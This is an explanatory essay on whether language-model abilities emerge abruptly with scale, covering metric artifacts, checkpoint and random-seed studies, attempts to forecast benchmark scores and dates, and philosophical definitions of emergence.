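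Training models of every size is expensive, but researchers can save copies of one model, called checkpoints, at many points during its training. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) used checkpoints to study BIG-Bench tasks on which performance seemed to improve suddenly when only finished models were compared. It reports that accuracy on those tasks was noisy but grew smoothly over the course of training, tracking the general improvement in predicting text. Finer sampling removed the jumps while the metric was still accuracy, so the jumps on those tasks came largely from comparing too few models.

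### How fast the loss has to fall

The derivation holds only if the loss on the answer tokens falls smoothly. The scaling laws describe the average loss over all kinds of text. The loss on the answer tokens need not follow that average, and judging by the numbers, it doesn't for some abilities.

Under the power law above, exact match equals $e^{-n\ell(N)}$. For the score to climb from 10% to 90%, the total loss on the answer, $n\ell$, has to fall from 2.3 to 0.105, a factor of about 22. That factor doesn't depend on the answer's length, so a longer answer moves the rise to larger models without making it steeper on a logarithmic axis. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.076, cutting the loss by a factor of 22 would take more than $10^{17}$ times as many parameters, so the score would rise extremely slowly. It can jump only if the loss on the particular answers falls much faster than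 the loss on text in general.

The derivation also works in reverse. Taking minus the logarithm of Brown and colleagues' scores for three-digit addition gives an implied total loss of 6.5 for the model with 125 million parameters, 4.7 for 6.7 billion, 2.5 for 13 billion and 0.2 for 175 billion. Across the six smallest models, the implied loss falls as a power of parameter count with an exponent of about 0.08, much like the loss on ordinary text. From 6.7 billion parameters upward, the exponent is about 0.94, roughly twelve times as large.

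This calculation is rough because it treats each score as the model's probability of giving the whole answer, and because the smallest scores come from a handful of correct answers. A program that always answered 999, the most likely sum, would score about 0.1%, not far below the smallest model's 0.15%. Still, the change in exponent is large. Exact-match scoring exaggerates the jump in GPT-3's addition accuracy, but correcting for it leaves a sharp bend that needs a separate explanation.

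Direct measurements of the loss also suggest an abrupt change on some tasks. Wei and colleagues measured LaMDA's loss on three BIG-Bench tasks that require a written answer: arithmetic with a modified rule, unscrambling words, and transliteration from the International Phonetic Alphabet, the notation that dictionaries use for pronunciation. The loss improved early, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect, but on all three tasks it began to fall faster at the point where the scores began to rise sharply. In the blog post, Wei describes the loss on modified arithmetic as slightly smoother than the score and the loss on transliteration as still having a large kink.

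Wei and colleagues also tried BIG-Bench's partial-credit metrics on three tasks, and performance still rose sharply on all of them. This is less convincing than it seems, because a metric that gives partial credit isn't necessarily smooth. Two of the metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, reward overlapping strings of words, and Schaeffer and colleagues found in simulations that both can fall steeply when the error rate per token rises only slightly. BLEU can even give zero to a perfect three-word answer, because its score depends on matching runs of four words. The kink in the loss is better evidence, because the loss is calculated from the model's probabilities without a cutoff or multiplication.

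### Sharp changes under continuous metrics

The most extensive evidence of this kind comes from Du and colleagues. They trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on between 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens, and tested checkpoints on 12 benchmarks about every 43 billion tokens. When they plotted performance against loss instead of model size, models of different sizes fell on the same curve. At a given loss, a small model trained for a long time did as well as a large one trained more briefly.

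On eight benchmarks, including TriviaQA, scores improved from the beginning. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. These four were MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects; its Chinese counterpart, C-Eval; and a set of school mathematics problems in English and in Chinese translation. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens each, and all stayed close to chance on those four benchmarks.

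They then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. The probability of the correct option had the same turning point as accuracy. The Brier score improved before that point, but only towards 0.75, the score of a model that gives every option equal probability, so the improvement didn't indicate knowledge. The flat stretch on these two exams therefore isn't an artifact of the metric. They scored the mathematics problems only by exact match, so the flat stretch there could still be an artifact. The figure of 2.2 isn't a universal constant, because the loss depends on the training text and on how the model divides it into tokens.

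Du and colleagues found that the performance curve bends sharply at a threshold, after which performance climbs gradually as the loss falls further. An ability with this profile has a definite starting point, but it doesn't go from near absent to well established over a small range of loss.

Much steeper changes appear within single training runs when researchers look at a narrower skill. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT, a model that learns by filling in blanked-out words, and tracked how it learned grammar. At around 20,000 to 30,000 of the 300,000 training steps they analysed, the loss itself dropped steeply. At the start of the drop, some of the model's attention heads (components that determine which other words the model uses when processing a given word) began to focus on grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object.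 Shortly afterwards, the model became much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

The sudden changes came at about the same time in all three runs. They remained when Chen and colleagues used continuous metrics, and when they plotted the results against a measure of the size of the model's parameter values instead of training steps. When they added a penalty that stopped the attention heads from focusing on related words, the later improvement in grammar did not appear. The jump is therefore hard to attribute to scoring, because preventing a change inside the model also prevented the jump.

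*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* reports similar jumps, at random times, in the Pythia models. On simple tasks, such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability that a model gives to the correct next token stays very low and then jumps between two neighbouring checkpoints, typically 1,000 steps apart in a training run of 143,000. Copying the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the later checkpoint into the earlier one recovered most of the improvement.

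These are changes over time, while the debate about emergent abilities is mostly about changes with size. The Pythia results suggest how the two are connected. The study covers five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten runs of each. Some of the smallest models, which tend to learn more slowly, had not acquired the skills when training ended. On the repetition task, all ten runs succeeded at 160 and at 410 million parameters. Someone who tested only finished models would therefore see an ability that small models lack and large ones have. But each test in the main analysis was a single question, the tasks were elementary, and no model had more than a billion parameters. Scores on a benchmark that averages over thousands of questions would probably change much more smoothly, because a model may learn each question at a different moment.

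The same averaging may explain why the overall loss is so smooth. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) argue that sudden improvements happen throughout training, but the total loss hides them by combining everything into one number. Their method groups training examples whose loss changes in similar ways. On both arithmetic and English text, it found groups with their own breakthroughs. Suppose a model learns a thousand skills, each in a single step and at a different time. The total loss then falls in a thousand tiny steps, which look like a smooth curve on a plot. A smooth total loss therefore doesn't show that the loss on any particular task falls smoothly.

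### Runs that differ only in their random seed

Nearly all published curves show only one model at each size. A number called the seed determines the random parameters a model starts with and the random order of its training examples. Very few groups can afford to train a large model twice to see how much the seed matters. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested this by training small models hundreds of times with different seeds.

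For one task, they trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, with 200 random seeds at each model size. At many sizes, the models fell into two clusters, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. The share of successes and the average score both grew gradually with size, but the most common outcome jumped from failure to success at one particular size. In a counting task, they found one seed for which scores rose steadily with size and another for which they jumped, with the same data and settings.

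A made-up example shows how an ability can seem to appear abruptly even when the chance of learning it rises steadily. Suppose that the chance of learning a task is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at four successive model sizes, and that each of many labs trains one model of each size. The average success rate across labs rises in a straight line. But each lab sees only whether its own four models succeed or fail. About 54% of labs will see failure at the smaller sizes and success at the larger ones, though the switch will happen at different sizes in different labs. About 39% will see a model succeed and a larger one fail, and the rest will see the same result at every size.

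Zhao and colleagues rescored the addition models by the highest loss on any token of the answer, a continuous metric, and the two clusters remained, so the gap between them is not an artifact of exact match. They also found a real threshold. No model with fewer than three layers, or with a single attention head per layer, did well on the longer sums, but a cluster of successful runs appeared as soon as models had three layers or two heads. The threshold was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so a curve with one run per size would usually put it too high.

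For larger models, the researchers used a substitute for full training that needs less compute. They replaced the parameters of the final attention layer and the output layer in Qwen2.5, a family of openly available models, with random ones. They then trained the models further on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, using 80 different seeds. With 10% MMLU questions, the scores of the half-billion-parameter version split into two clusters, while the 1.5-billion-parameter version consistently scored at around the guessing level or above. The clusters also appeared in the loss on MMLU, but the loss on the training text had a smooth distribution with a single peak across seeds, so the split was specific to the exam.

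The clusters in the Qwen2.5 result differed mainly in whether models had learned the answer format, so the result is weaker evidence about knowledge than it may seem. Models in the lower cluster scored near 0%, below the 25% expected from guessing, because they failed to reply with one of the four letters. Zhao and colleagues suggest that learning the format also causes sudden rises on MMLU in general. That can't fully explain the threshold that Du and colleagues found, because one of their smoothly improving benchmarks, a reading comprehension exam called RACE, used much the same multiple-choice format.

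This objection does not apply to the grammar experiments, in which models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both the correct English rule and a superficial rule based on word order. Most three-layer models scored around 70% on sentences that distinguished the two rules, so they applied neither consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100% because they consistently applied the correct rule, and some scored 0% because they consistently applied the superficial one.

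### Which jumps are artifacts

When small models score exactly zero, it is often because the test is too short. More questions will usually reveal a low success rate that was already rising. The steepness of a curve is an artifact when the loss on the answers falls smoothly and exact-match scoring turns that into a late, fast rise. The number of parameters at which an ability "appears" is often partly luck when it comes from one training run at each size.

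Other jumps remain after all these corrections. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, concludes that the choice of metric explains only some reported cases, because researchers also see sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the loss on single examples and in models' internal representations. According to the review, it is still unclear which sudden changes in behaviour reflect a change in the model's internal mechanisms.

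The jumps that remain are mostly in small models and in narrow skills, such as a grammatical rule, a copying pattern or a method for adding. On broad exams, the scores of models with up to 32 billion parameters still stay flat for a stretch, then climb gradually. This is roughly what one would expect if models learn narrow skills suddenly, but at different times, and a broad ability requires many of them. There is therefore less reason to expect abrupt jumps in broader abilities.

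Addition is a narrow skill within a large model, GPT-3. Exact-match scoring exaggerated the jump in addition performance between model sizes, though the performance curve still bends after correcting for this. But Brown and colleagues trained only one model of each size, so nobody knows whether a second model with 6.7 billion parameters, trained from a different seed, would have learned to add.

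## Whether an ability's arrival can be forecast

An ability that improves gradually can still be very hard to forecast. Fitting a smooth curve to the scores of existing models is easy, but forecasting requires predicting the score of a model that nobody has trained yet.

Take two invented tasks, A and B. On both, the success rate depends on computation as follows:

$$\text{success} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-3(x-m)}}$$

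Here $x$ is the base-10 logarithm of the number of arithmetic operations in the training run, and $m$ is the value of $x$ at which a model succeeds half the time. The value of $m$ is 24 for task A and 25 for task B.

| Training operations | Success on A | Success on B |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{21}$ | 0.012% | 0.0006% |
| $10^{22}$ | 0.25% | 0.012% |
| $10^{23}$ | 4.7% | 0.25% |
| $10^{24}$ | 50% | 4.7% |
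| $10^{25}$ | 95% | 50% |

Neither curve contains a jump. But suppose a developer has trained models only up to $10^{21}$ operations and tests them on 1,000 questions per task. The largest model will most likely score zero on both tasks, with a probability of 88% for A and 99% for B. At $10^{24}$ operations, a model gets half the questions right on A and about one in twenty on B. A smooth curve fits either result once that model exists, but until then the developer has only two scores of zero to forecast from.

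A longer test would help, but the developer would need about 24,000 questions for a 95% chance of seeing even one correct answer on A. Even knowing the exact success rate at $10^{21}$ operations wouldn't be enough to forecast success at larger scales, because the steepness of the curve is also unknown. If the 3 in the formula were a 2 and $m$ were 25.5, success at $10^{21}$ would be the same as on A, but success at $10^{24}$ would be 4.7%. To tell these two curves apart, the developer could test a second model at $10^{20}$ operations, where A gives about 6 successes per million attempts and the other curve gives about 17.

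Testing a larger model improves a forecast more than adding questions to the test. At $10^{22}$ operations, a hundredth of the target, a model given 1,000 questions on each task would usually answer at least one correctly on A and none on B.

### How far the metric argument reaches

In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues claimed that performance measured with linear or continuous metrics shows "smooth, continuous, predictable changes". This holds in their simplified model, where the exact-match score is the chance of getting one token right raised to the power of the answer's length. Suppose that models with 100 million and 1 billion parameters have losses of 0.8 and 0.4 per token on answers ten tokens long. If the loss follows a power law, it halves with every tenfold increase in size, so the forecast is 0.2 at 10 billion parameters and 0.1 at 100 billion. The exact-match scores for the four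 sizes are then 0.03%, 1.8%, 14% and 37%.

The smallest model would probably score zero on 1,000 questions. A developer with access to the model can instead forecast from the probability it assigns to each correct answer, however small, which is better than extending a flat line of zero scores.

Forecasting an ability's arrival depends on knowing the task and the length of the answer, and on measuring the loss precisely. Many tasks don't meet these conditions. A programming problem has many correct solutions of different lengths, so the probability of any one string of tokens isn't the probability of success. The loss on the answers also has to keep following the same power law, and it apparently didn't for GPT-3's three-digit addition.

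Schaeffer and colleagues didn't try to forecast the score of the largest of their four GPT-3 models from the scores of the other three. The closest they came was to predict how a single model's accuracy would fall as answers got longer.

A forecaster also has to choose a smooth metric to stand in for the score before the result is known, and then convert the predicted metric into a predicted score. Even if the forecast of the smooth metric is correct, the forecaster may not know whether the model can do the task. Suppose the forecast correctly says that a model will get an average of one token wrong in each ten-token answer. If every answer contains exactly one mistake, the exact-match score is 0%. If the mistakes are independent, it is about 35%. If a tenth of the answers have every token wrong and the rest have no mistakes, it is 90%.

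Wei made a similar point in reply to the metric argument. A smooth substitute metric would be very significant if it let people predict the score they care about, but Wei had seen no substantial evidence that one did. For Wei, the open question was whether someone with only small models could predict a large model's loss on a task and then convert that loss into an exact-match score.

### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

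The best-known attempt to forecast a test score across a large gap in scale is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The company first forecast GPT-4's loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data. It fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. It made the forecast shortly after training began, without looking at partial results, and the forecast was very accurate.

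OpenAI then forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a benchmark of Python programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. It recorded the forecasts before GPT-4's training ended. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The forecast published as an example, for the third-easiest group, was very accurate. The others were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group.

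This comes close to what Wei asked for, because a program either works or doesn't. But OpenAI limited the method to problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once in many attempts, because it couldn't measure lower success rates. The equivalent in the invented tasks is asking enough questions to get a score above zero. The method doesn't cover problems that small models never solve, which are the ones people usually call emergent.

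The forecast was also for the average logarithm of the pass rate, which is not the same as a score. Two problems with pass rates of 10% each have the same average logarithm as one problem at 100% and another at 1%, but the average pass rate is 10% in the first case and about 50% in the second.

Wei calls the difference between this success and the failure to predict some BIG-Bench results "night and day". Rogers and Luccioni rightly object that the comparison isn't like-for-like, because only OpenAI had planned for its target. But someone who had planned for the BIG-Bench tasks might still have failed to forecast the results.

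One task in the GPT-4 report suggests that planning isn't always enough. Hindsight Neglect tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds rather than its outcome. Performance had been getting worse as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so anyone extending the earlier results would have wrongly predicted a further decline. OpenAI gives the task as an example of a capability that remains hard to predict. It isn't a clean test either, because some of the smaller models in the comparison were ones OpenAI already offered to customers rather than small runs built to match GPT-4. A clean test would need one forecaster, one family of models and a list of tasks fixed in advance, including some on which the small models score zero.

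If Rogers and Luccioni are right that forecasts work mainly for targets chosen beforehand, forecasts are of little help to anyone worried about an ability that no one has thought of testing.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast

Scores on multiple-choice exams ought to be easier to forecast, because the forecaster knows every possible answer. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) investigates why forecasts of these scores have been so poor. Its findings limit the claims of the 2023 paper on metrics, whose three authors all worked on the later study.

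The researchers tested five families of openly available models on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they followed the calculation that turns a model's probabilities into a point. It starts with the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct option, out of everything it might write next. Undoing the logarithm gives the probability itself, $p(\text{correct})$. The next step ignores everything except the available options and works out the correct option's share:

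$$\text{share} = \frac{p(\text{correct})}{\sum_i p(\text{option}_i)}$$

Finally, the model earns a point if the correct option has the largest share.

At each step, Schaeffer and colleagues calculated how closely each question's score correlated with computation across the models in a family. A correlation of 1 means that the models rank in the same order by score as by computation. On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the start. Undoing the logarithm didn't change this figure, because it preserves the models' order. Working out the share lowered it to about 40%, and awarding points lowered it further. The pattern was similar on the other benchmarks.

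The damage comes from the wrong options, as an invented question with four options shows:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 1% | 10% |
| Probability of one tempting wrong option | 0.2% | 15% |
| Probability of each other wrong option | 0.2% | 1% |
| Correct option's share | 63% | 37% |
| Points | 1 | 0 |

The larger model is ten times as likely to produce the correct answer but still gets the question wrong. Something like this is probably common, because a model that learns what kind of answer a question calls for will also assign more probability to plausible wrong answers. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect options tend to rise together as computation increases. But for any given probability of the correct option, the probability of the incorrect ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

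The continuous Brier score doesn't solve this problem. Using it made LaMDA's sudden improvements disappear in the 2023 paper, which described the result as predictable. In the 2024 study, however, switching from the correct option's share to the Brier score barely changed the correlations. The Brier score is calculated from the shares, which already depend on the wrong options. For the invented question, it worsens from 0.19 to 0.71 (lower is better), and the points get worse too. A continuous metric can therefore remove a jump without making the score easier to forecast.

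The start of the chain supports the earlier argument, since the probability of the correct answer rises fairly steadily on most questions. But a rank correlation is a weak test of predictability, because it would be perfect even if the loss fell slowly for years and then dropped sharply.

The results for single questions also may not carry over to whole exams. Suppose a family has eight models, and a question goes from wrong to right at the second-smallest and stays right. Its correlation with computation is only 0.58, although the pattern is regular. Some of the final fall, when the share becomes a point, is therefore due to arithmetic. This doesn't explain the larger fall, from 90% to 40%, which happens before any points are awarded. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that averaging over many questions doesn't cancel out the effects of wrong options. They also cite earlier studies in which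 averages over many benchmarks were easier to predict than single tasks, so averaging seems to help at least somewhat.

The researchers made no forecasts, because they had every model's results from the start. They suggest fitting a separate trend to each wrong option on each question, but leave open whether anyone could extend such trends to larger models.

### How often scores follow the loss

Another approach is to forecast the loss and then convert it into a score. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often a simple conversion exists, using 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues. On 18 of them (39%), the scores closely fit a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the others, scores fell as the loss improved, rose and fell, varied erratically, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then climbed.

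The 39% figure is the share of tasks with good fits to known results, not the share that could have been forecast. A close fit may stop holding for larger models, but an S-shaped formula might succeed on some of the tasks where a straight line failed.

Some of the irregularity also comes from the experiments rather than the abilities. Lourie and colleagues compared ten of the tasks with results from a second project, and three behaved differently. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in one project but followed a clean trend in the other. The experimental setups differed, including in the number of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second project, apparently because the models tested there covered too narrow a range of losses.

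Even the text on which researchers measure the loss can change which training data looks better. On CoQA, a question-answering benchmark, one set of training data looked better than another when Lourie and colleagues measured the loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on computer code.

The conversion from loss to score works better when all the models learn from the same data, which is how Du and colleagues got models of different sizes to fall on a single curve. To forecast a score that starts out flat, one could train a small model until its score has begun to rise, then use it to predict a larger model's score at the same loss. But this requires at least one model whose score has begun to rise, and that hadn't happened in any of the 28 models they trained with less compute.

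Forecasting the loss is also harder than the smooth plots suggest. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with up to 268 million. The laws' accuracy depended mainly on how thoroughly they had searched for good training settings. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they could not find a usable law, and they needed 256 for an accurate one. Small models were far more sensitive to these settings than larger ones.

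Even careful scaling laws disagreed when the researchers extended them far beyond the data. Laws fitted to separate samples of 128 runs agreed near the data but gave very different estimates of the floor below which the loss can't fall, and that floor largely determines a long extrapolation. In one comparison of two designs, which one was forecast to do better at very large sizes depended on whether the researchers assumed that both had the same floor. These difficulties make OpenAI's accurate forecast across a factor of 10,000 seem more impressive.

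Lourie and colleagues argue that, when the training data is fixed, models with the same loss have the same abilities, even if nobody can predict what those abilities will be. A developer choosing between two designs can therefore pick the one with the better scaling law for loss without forecasting any abilities. This is much less helpful to someone who wants to know what the chosen model will be able to do.

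### Newer methods

One way to test a forecasting method is to fit it to smaller models, forecast the scores of larger ones and compare the forecasts with the actual scores. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) does this for pass rates on one benchmark. Forecasts were useful when the largest model in the fit had at least about a hundredth of the target's computation. When all the fitted models were smaller than that, the errors grew and the fitted formula became unreliable. Within the useful range, the error levelled off at around 10% of the logarithm of the pass rate, so for a true pass rate of 10% the forecast would be between 8% and 13%. Forecasting the chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts required a larger model in the fit, with about a thirtieth of the target's computation.

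Three papers from 2026 try to improve on fixed formulas of this kind.

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a neural network to forecast how other networks' scores develop. It learned from 144 training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, and from those models' scores on 66 tasks. Given the first 20% of a new run, it forecasts the scores for the remaining 80%. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for a formula that describes an S-shaped curve, even though the formula used the true future loss. The network was also more accurate than the formula on models with up to 12 billion parameters, and on 13 tasks left out of its training.

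An error of two points is less impressive than it sounds, because scores vary little in models this small. On MMLU, always guessing the average score from earlier runs would have given an error of 3.9 points, compared with the network's 2.0. Hu and colleagues also tested how well the network could predict which of two runs would end up with the better score. Its predictions were right 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the formula and 50% for chance.

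The network also gives a range with each forecast, and its 80% ranges contained 77.6% of the results. Well-calibrated ranges are useful because runs that differ only in their random seed can succeed or fail, and in those cases even a perfect forecaster can only give odds. But the method works only once a run is under way, and only for multiple-choice tasks.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, studied how to choose a smooth stand-in beforehand. They gave models worked solutions from stronger models and recorded how well each model predicted the next token. They did this because a model may assign high probability to the right steps before it can produce them unaided. Combining ten statistics with eight ways of weighting them gave 80 possible stand-ins. To choose one without looking at the final result, they fitted each stand-in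 to the first half of the early checkpoints and kept the one that best predicted the second half.

The stand-in was tested on a single 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-3-7B, using checkpoints up to step 80,000 to forecast the model's score after 1.4 million training steps. Across ten multiple-choice benchmarks, the typical error averaged 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast from the loss and 5.5 for one from the amount of computation. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the stand-in's forecast was off by 0.3 points and the other two by about 10.

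Yet the stand-in was the best predictor on only five of the ten benchmarks. On ARC Easy, its forecast was off by 4.9 points, while the forecast from loss was off by 0.1. On OpenBookQA, its forecast was off by 6.9 points, while the forecast from computation was almost exactly right. A forecaster would have had little basis for knowing which predictor to use for each benchmark. Patel and colleagues also found no single stand-in that worked best everywhere. They did not test forecasts of accuracy on hard reasoning problems, where small models are most likely to score near zero.

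Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, asked how high a score developers can reach with a given amount of computation in initial training, after further training for practical use. They used results from about 7,000 models on six benchmarks. For each benchmark, they fitted an S-shaped curve that 98% of models should fall below, then checked it against newer models, usually those from the following three months. On four benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of 98%. On difficult mathematics problems, newer models kept scoring above the curve.

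The four stable results are a weaker success than they may seem. The share below a curve can't exceed 100%, so a curve that is far too high would also pass this test, although the researchers used a second measure that penalizes this. On average, the S-shaped curve was off by 2.2 points in this test, and a flat line, drawn without regard to computation, was off by 3.6. Zhang and colleagues also compared old and new models only within the range of computation that both covered. The study therefore shows whether a curve stays valid as training methods change, but not whether it extends to larger models.

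The curve did not stay valid for mathematics, probably because developers found better ways to train models on the subject. Models that had not yet had this further training also scored well below the curve on mathematics, but close to it on tests of knowledge. A forecast can therefore be correct for a model before further training and still badly underestimate what the model will be able to do afterward.

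### Forecasting dates

People outside AI companies usually want to know the date when an ability will arrive, and have little use for a forecast of how many training operations it will take. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts by date, including Todd's own. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd had expected the climb from about a third to nearly full marks to take around four years, but it took about nine months.

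Todd forecast that models would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, by the end of 2026. This was well above the average forecast from experts, superforecasters and the public, but models had reached 53% by the end of 2025. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

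Todd offers two explanations for the benchmark forecasts. AI had been progressing faster since 2024, and in early 2025 it wasn't clear whether this would last, so Todd often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. Todd had also misjudged what steady progress looks like when scores are low, where a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. In the same way, success on the invented task A rises by 4.5 percentage points between $10^{22}$ and $10^{23}$ operations and by 45 over the next tenfold increase, though the formula doesn't change.

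Forecasting a date is a different problem from extrapolating over scale. A scaling forecast predicts what more computation would do if the design and training method stayed the same. Someone forecasting abilities at the end of 2026 also has to guess how much computation companies will buy, how they will change their training methods, how long they will let models reason about each problem and what tools they will provide. Todd's error on FrontierMath could have come from any of these, so it isn't evidence that scores fail to follow computation when everything else stays the same. Someone with a perfect scaling law for the models of 2025 could have been just as wrong about the date. Forecasts of cyber ability, discussed below, have the same complication.

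Forecasters can sometimes get the date about right without a scaling law. The research group METR measures tasks by how long they take humans, and estimates the longest tasks that models can complete with a given reliability. Most forecasters expected models to reach three hours at 80% reliability by the end of 2026, but models reached that level in April. Todd had predicted six hours, which by October looked about right.

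Most of the errors were in the same direction. According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Forecasters can learn from a consistent error, and Todd reports doing better after correcting both mistakes by the end of 2025. *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers found extreme, also came fairly close, with events moving 70% to 90% as fast as it described. This is some evidence that the pace could have been foreseen, though it doesn't prove the scenario's method was sound, since with enough forecasters someone will be nearly right by luck.

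## Whether abilities are emergent in the physicist's or philosopher's sense

You can't tell whether an ability is emergent from whether anyone forecast it, as the example of gas pressure showed. Philosophers and scientists have argued about the word "emergent" for about a century, mostly over whether an emergent property has to be unpredictable, and for whom. None of the definitions below requires an emergent property to appear suddenly.

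### Rebuilding the world from simple laws

Wei and colleagues cite Anderson's *More Is Different* (1972) for their definition of emergence, though the essay never uses the word. Anderson was objecting to the idea that only physicists who look for basic laws do fundamental work. He accepts that everything, including living things, obeys those laws, but argues that being able to break everything down into simple laws doesn't mean anyone could start from them and work out what the world contains. Larger collections of particles behave in new ways, and scientists need new concepts to understand them.

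Anderson's main example is ammonia. Its molecule is a pyramid, with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. According to quantum mechanics, the nitrogen can slip between the hydrogens and come out on the other side, turning the pyramid inside out about 30 billion times a second. The laws favour neither pyramid, so a molecule whose state stays constant over time has to be an equal mixture of the two, with no top or bottom. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, inverts a tenth as often, by Anderson's figures. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still and should also invert, but nobody had seen it do so at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule of about 40 atoms never inverts. It keeps its left-handed or right-handed form, although the laws favour neither. Physicists call this broken symmetry, and Anderson uses it to explain how a difference in size becomes a difference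 in kind.

The inversions become gradually rarer along this series, until it makes more sense to treat the molecule as having a fixed shape. Anderson writes that a crystal shows its symmetry "suddenly and unpredictably", but adds that 19th-century scientists could deduce the regularity of crystals without complicated reasoning.

Superconductivity, in which some metals lose all electrical resistance when very cold, is a better example of unpredictability. Physicists already knew that it happened, and they had every law they needed to explain it for 30 years before they managed to do so. This was a limit on what people could work out, and Anderson doesn't claim that getting from the laws to the behaviour was impossible in principle. But the survey *Emergence* lists several states of matter that theorists did predict before anyone had made them, including topological insulators, which conduct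 electricity only on their surface. The theorists worked from simplified models, though, and never from the basic laws for a particular material.

Anderson's argument carries over to language models fairly well. Engineers know the rule that each artificial neuron follows, but they can't work out from it what billions of neurons will do together. However, someone who extends a benchmark curve is predicting a model's performance from that of smaller whole models, not from the behavior of its parts, so a failed extrapolation isn't the kind of failure Anderson described.

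### What nobody could deduce even in principle

The philosopher C. D. Broad had used ammonia to make a much stronger claim. In *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925), he imagined a "mathematical archangel" who knew everything about the microscopic world. According to Closer to Truth's *Broad's Emergent Mind and Psychic Psi Factors*, Broad argued that even the archangel could not deduce that ammonia smells acrid. The link between the molecule and the smell would be a separate law of nature, discoverable only by smelling ammonia. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* reports that Samuel Alexander, in the same tradition, took a similar view of life, writing in 1920 that investigators must accept it as a new quality that "admits no explanation".

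Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls this strong emergence. A property is strongly emergent if truths about it can't be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the parts. Chalmers thinks there is exactly one clear case, consciousness. A property is weakly emergent if it is merely unexpected, given the principles that govern the parts. Chalmers kept both definitions, with small changes, in a better-known 2006 book chapter.

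Strong emergence is defined by what a perfect reasoner with complete information could not deduce, so a human's failure to predict an ability cannot show that it is strongly emergent. Weak emergence depends on who is making the prediction. In a 1990 note included in the 2002 paper, Chalmers calls emergence "a psychological property" that depends partly on how hard an observer finds the deduction and how interesting they find the result.

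The abilities of language models are not strongly emergent. Havlík points out that a trained network with fixed parameters always gives the same output for the same input. Chatbots usually add some randomness when they choose each token, but the probabilities come from the same calculation. Anyone with the parameters and enough time could work out GPT-3's reply to a sum by hand, and so could Broad's archangel. If a language model were conscious, Broad and Chalmers might well call its consciousness strongly emergent, but whether it is conscious is a separate question from what it can do.

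Some abilities have clearly been weakly emergent in Chalmers's sense, since they surprised people who knew how the networks worked. This doesn't establish much, because an ability stops being emergent for anyone who comes to expect it.

### What takes a simulation to find out

Bedau's *Weak Emergence* (1997) defines the term differently from Chalmers, although Chalmers cites the paper as if the two agreed. For Bedau, a property of a system is weakly emergent if someone can derive it from the starting conditions and the rules for the parts, but only by simulating the system step by step.

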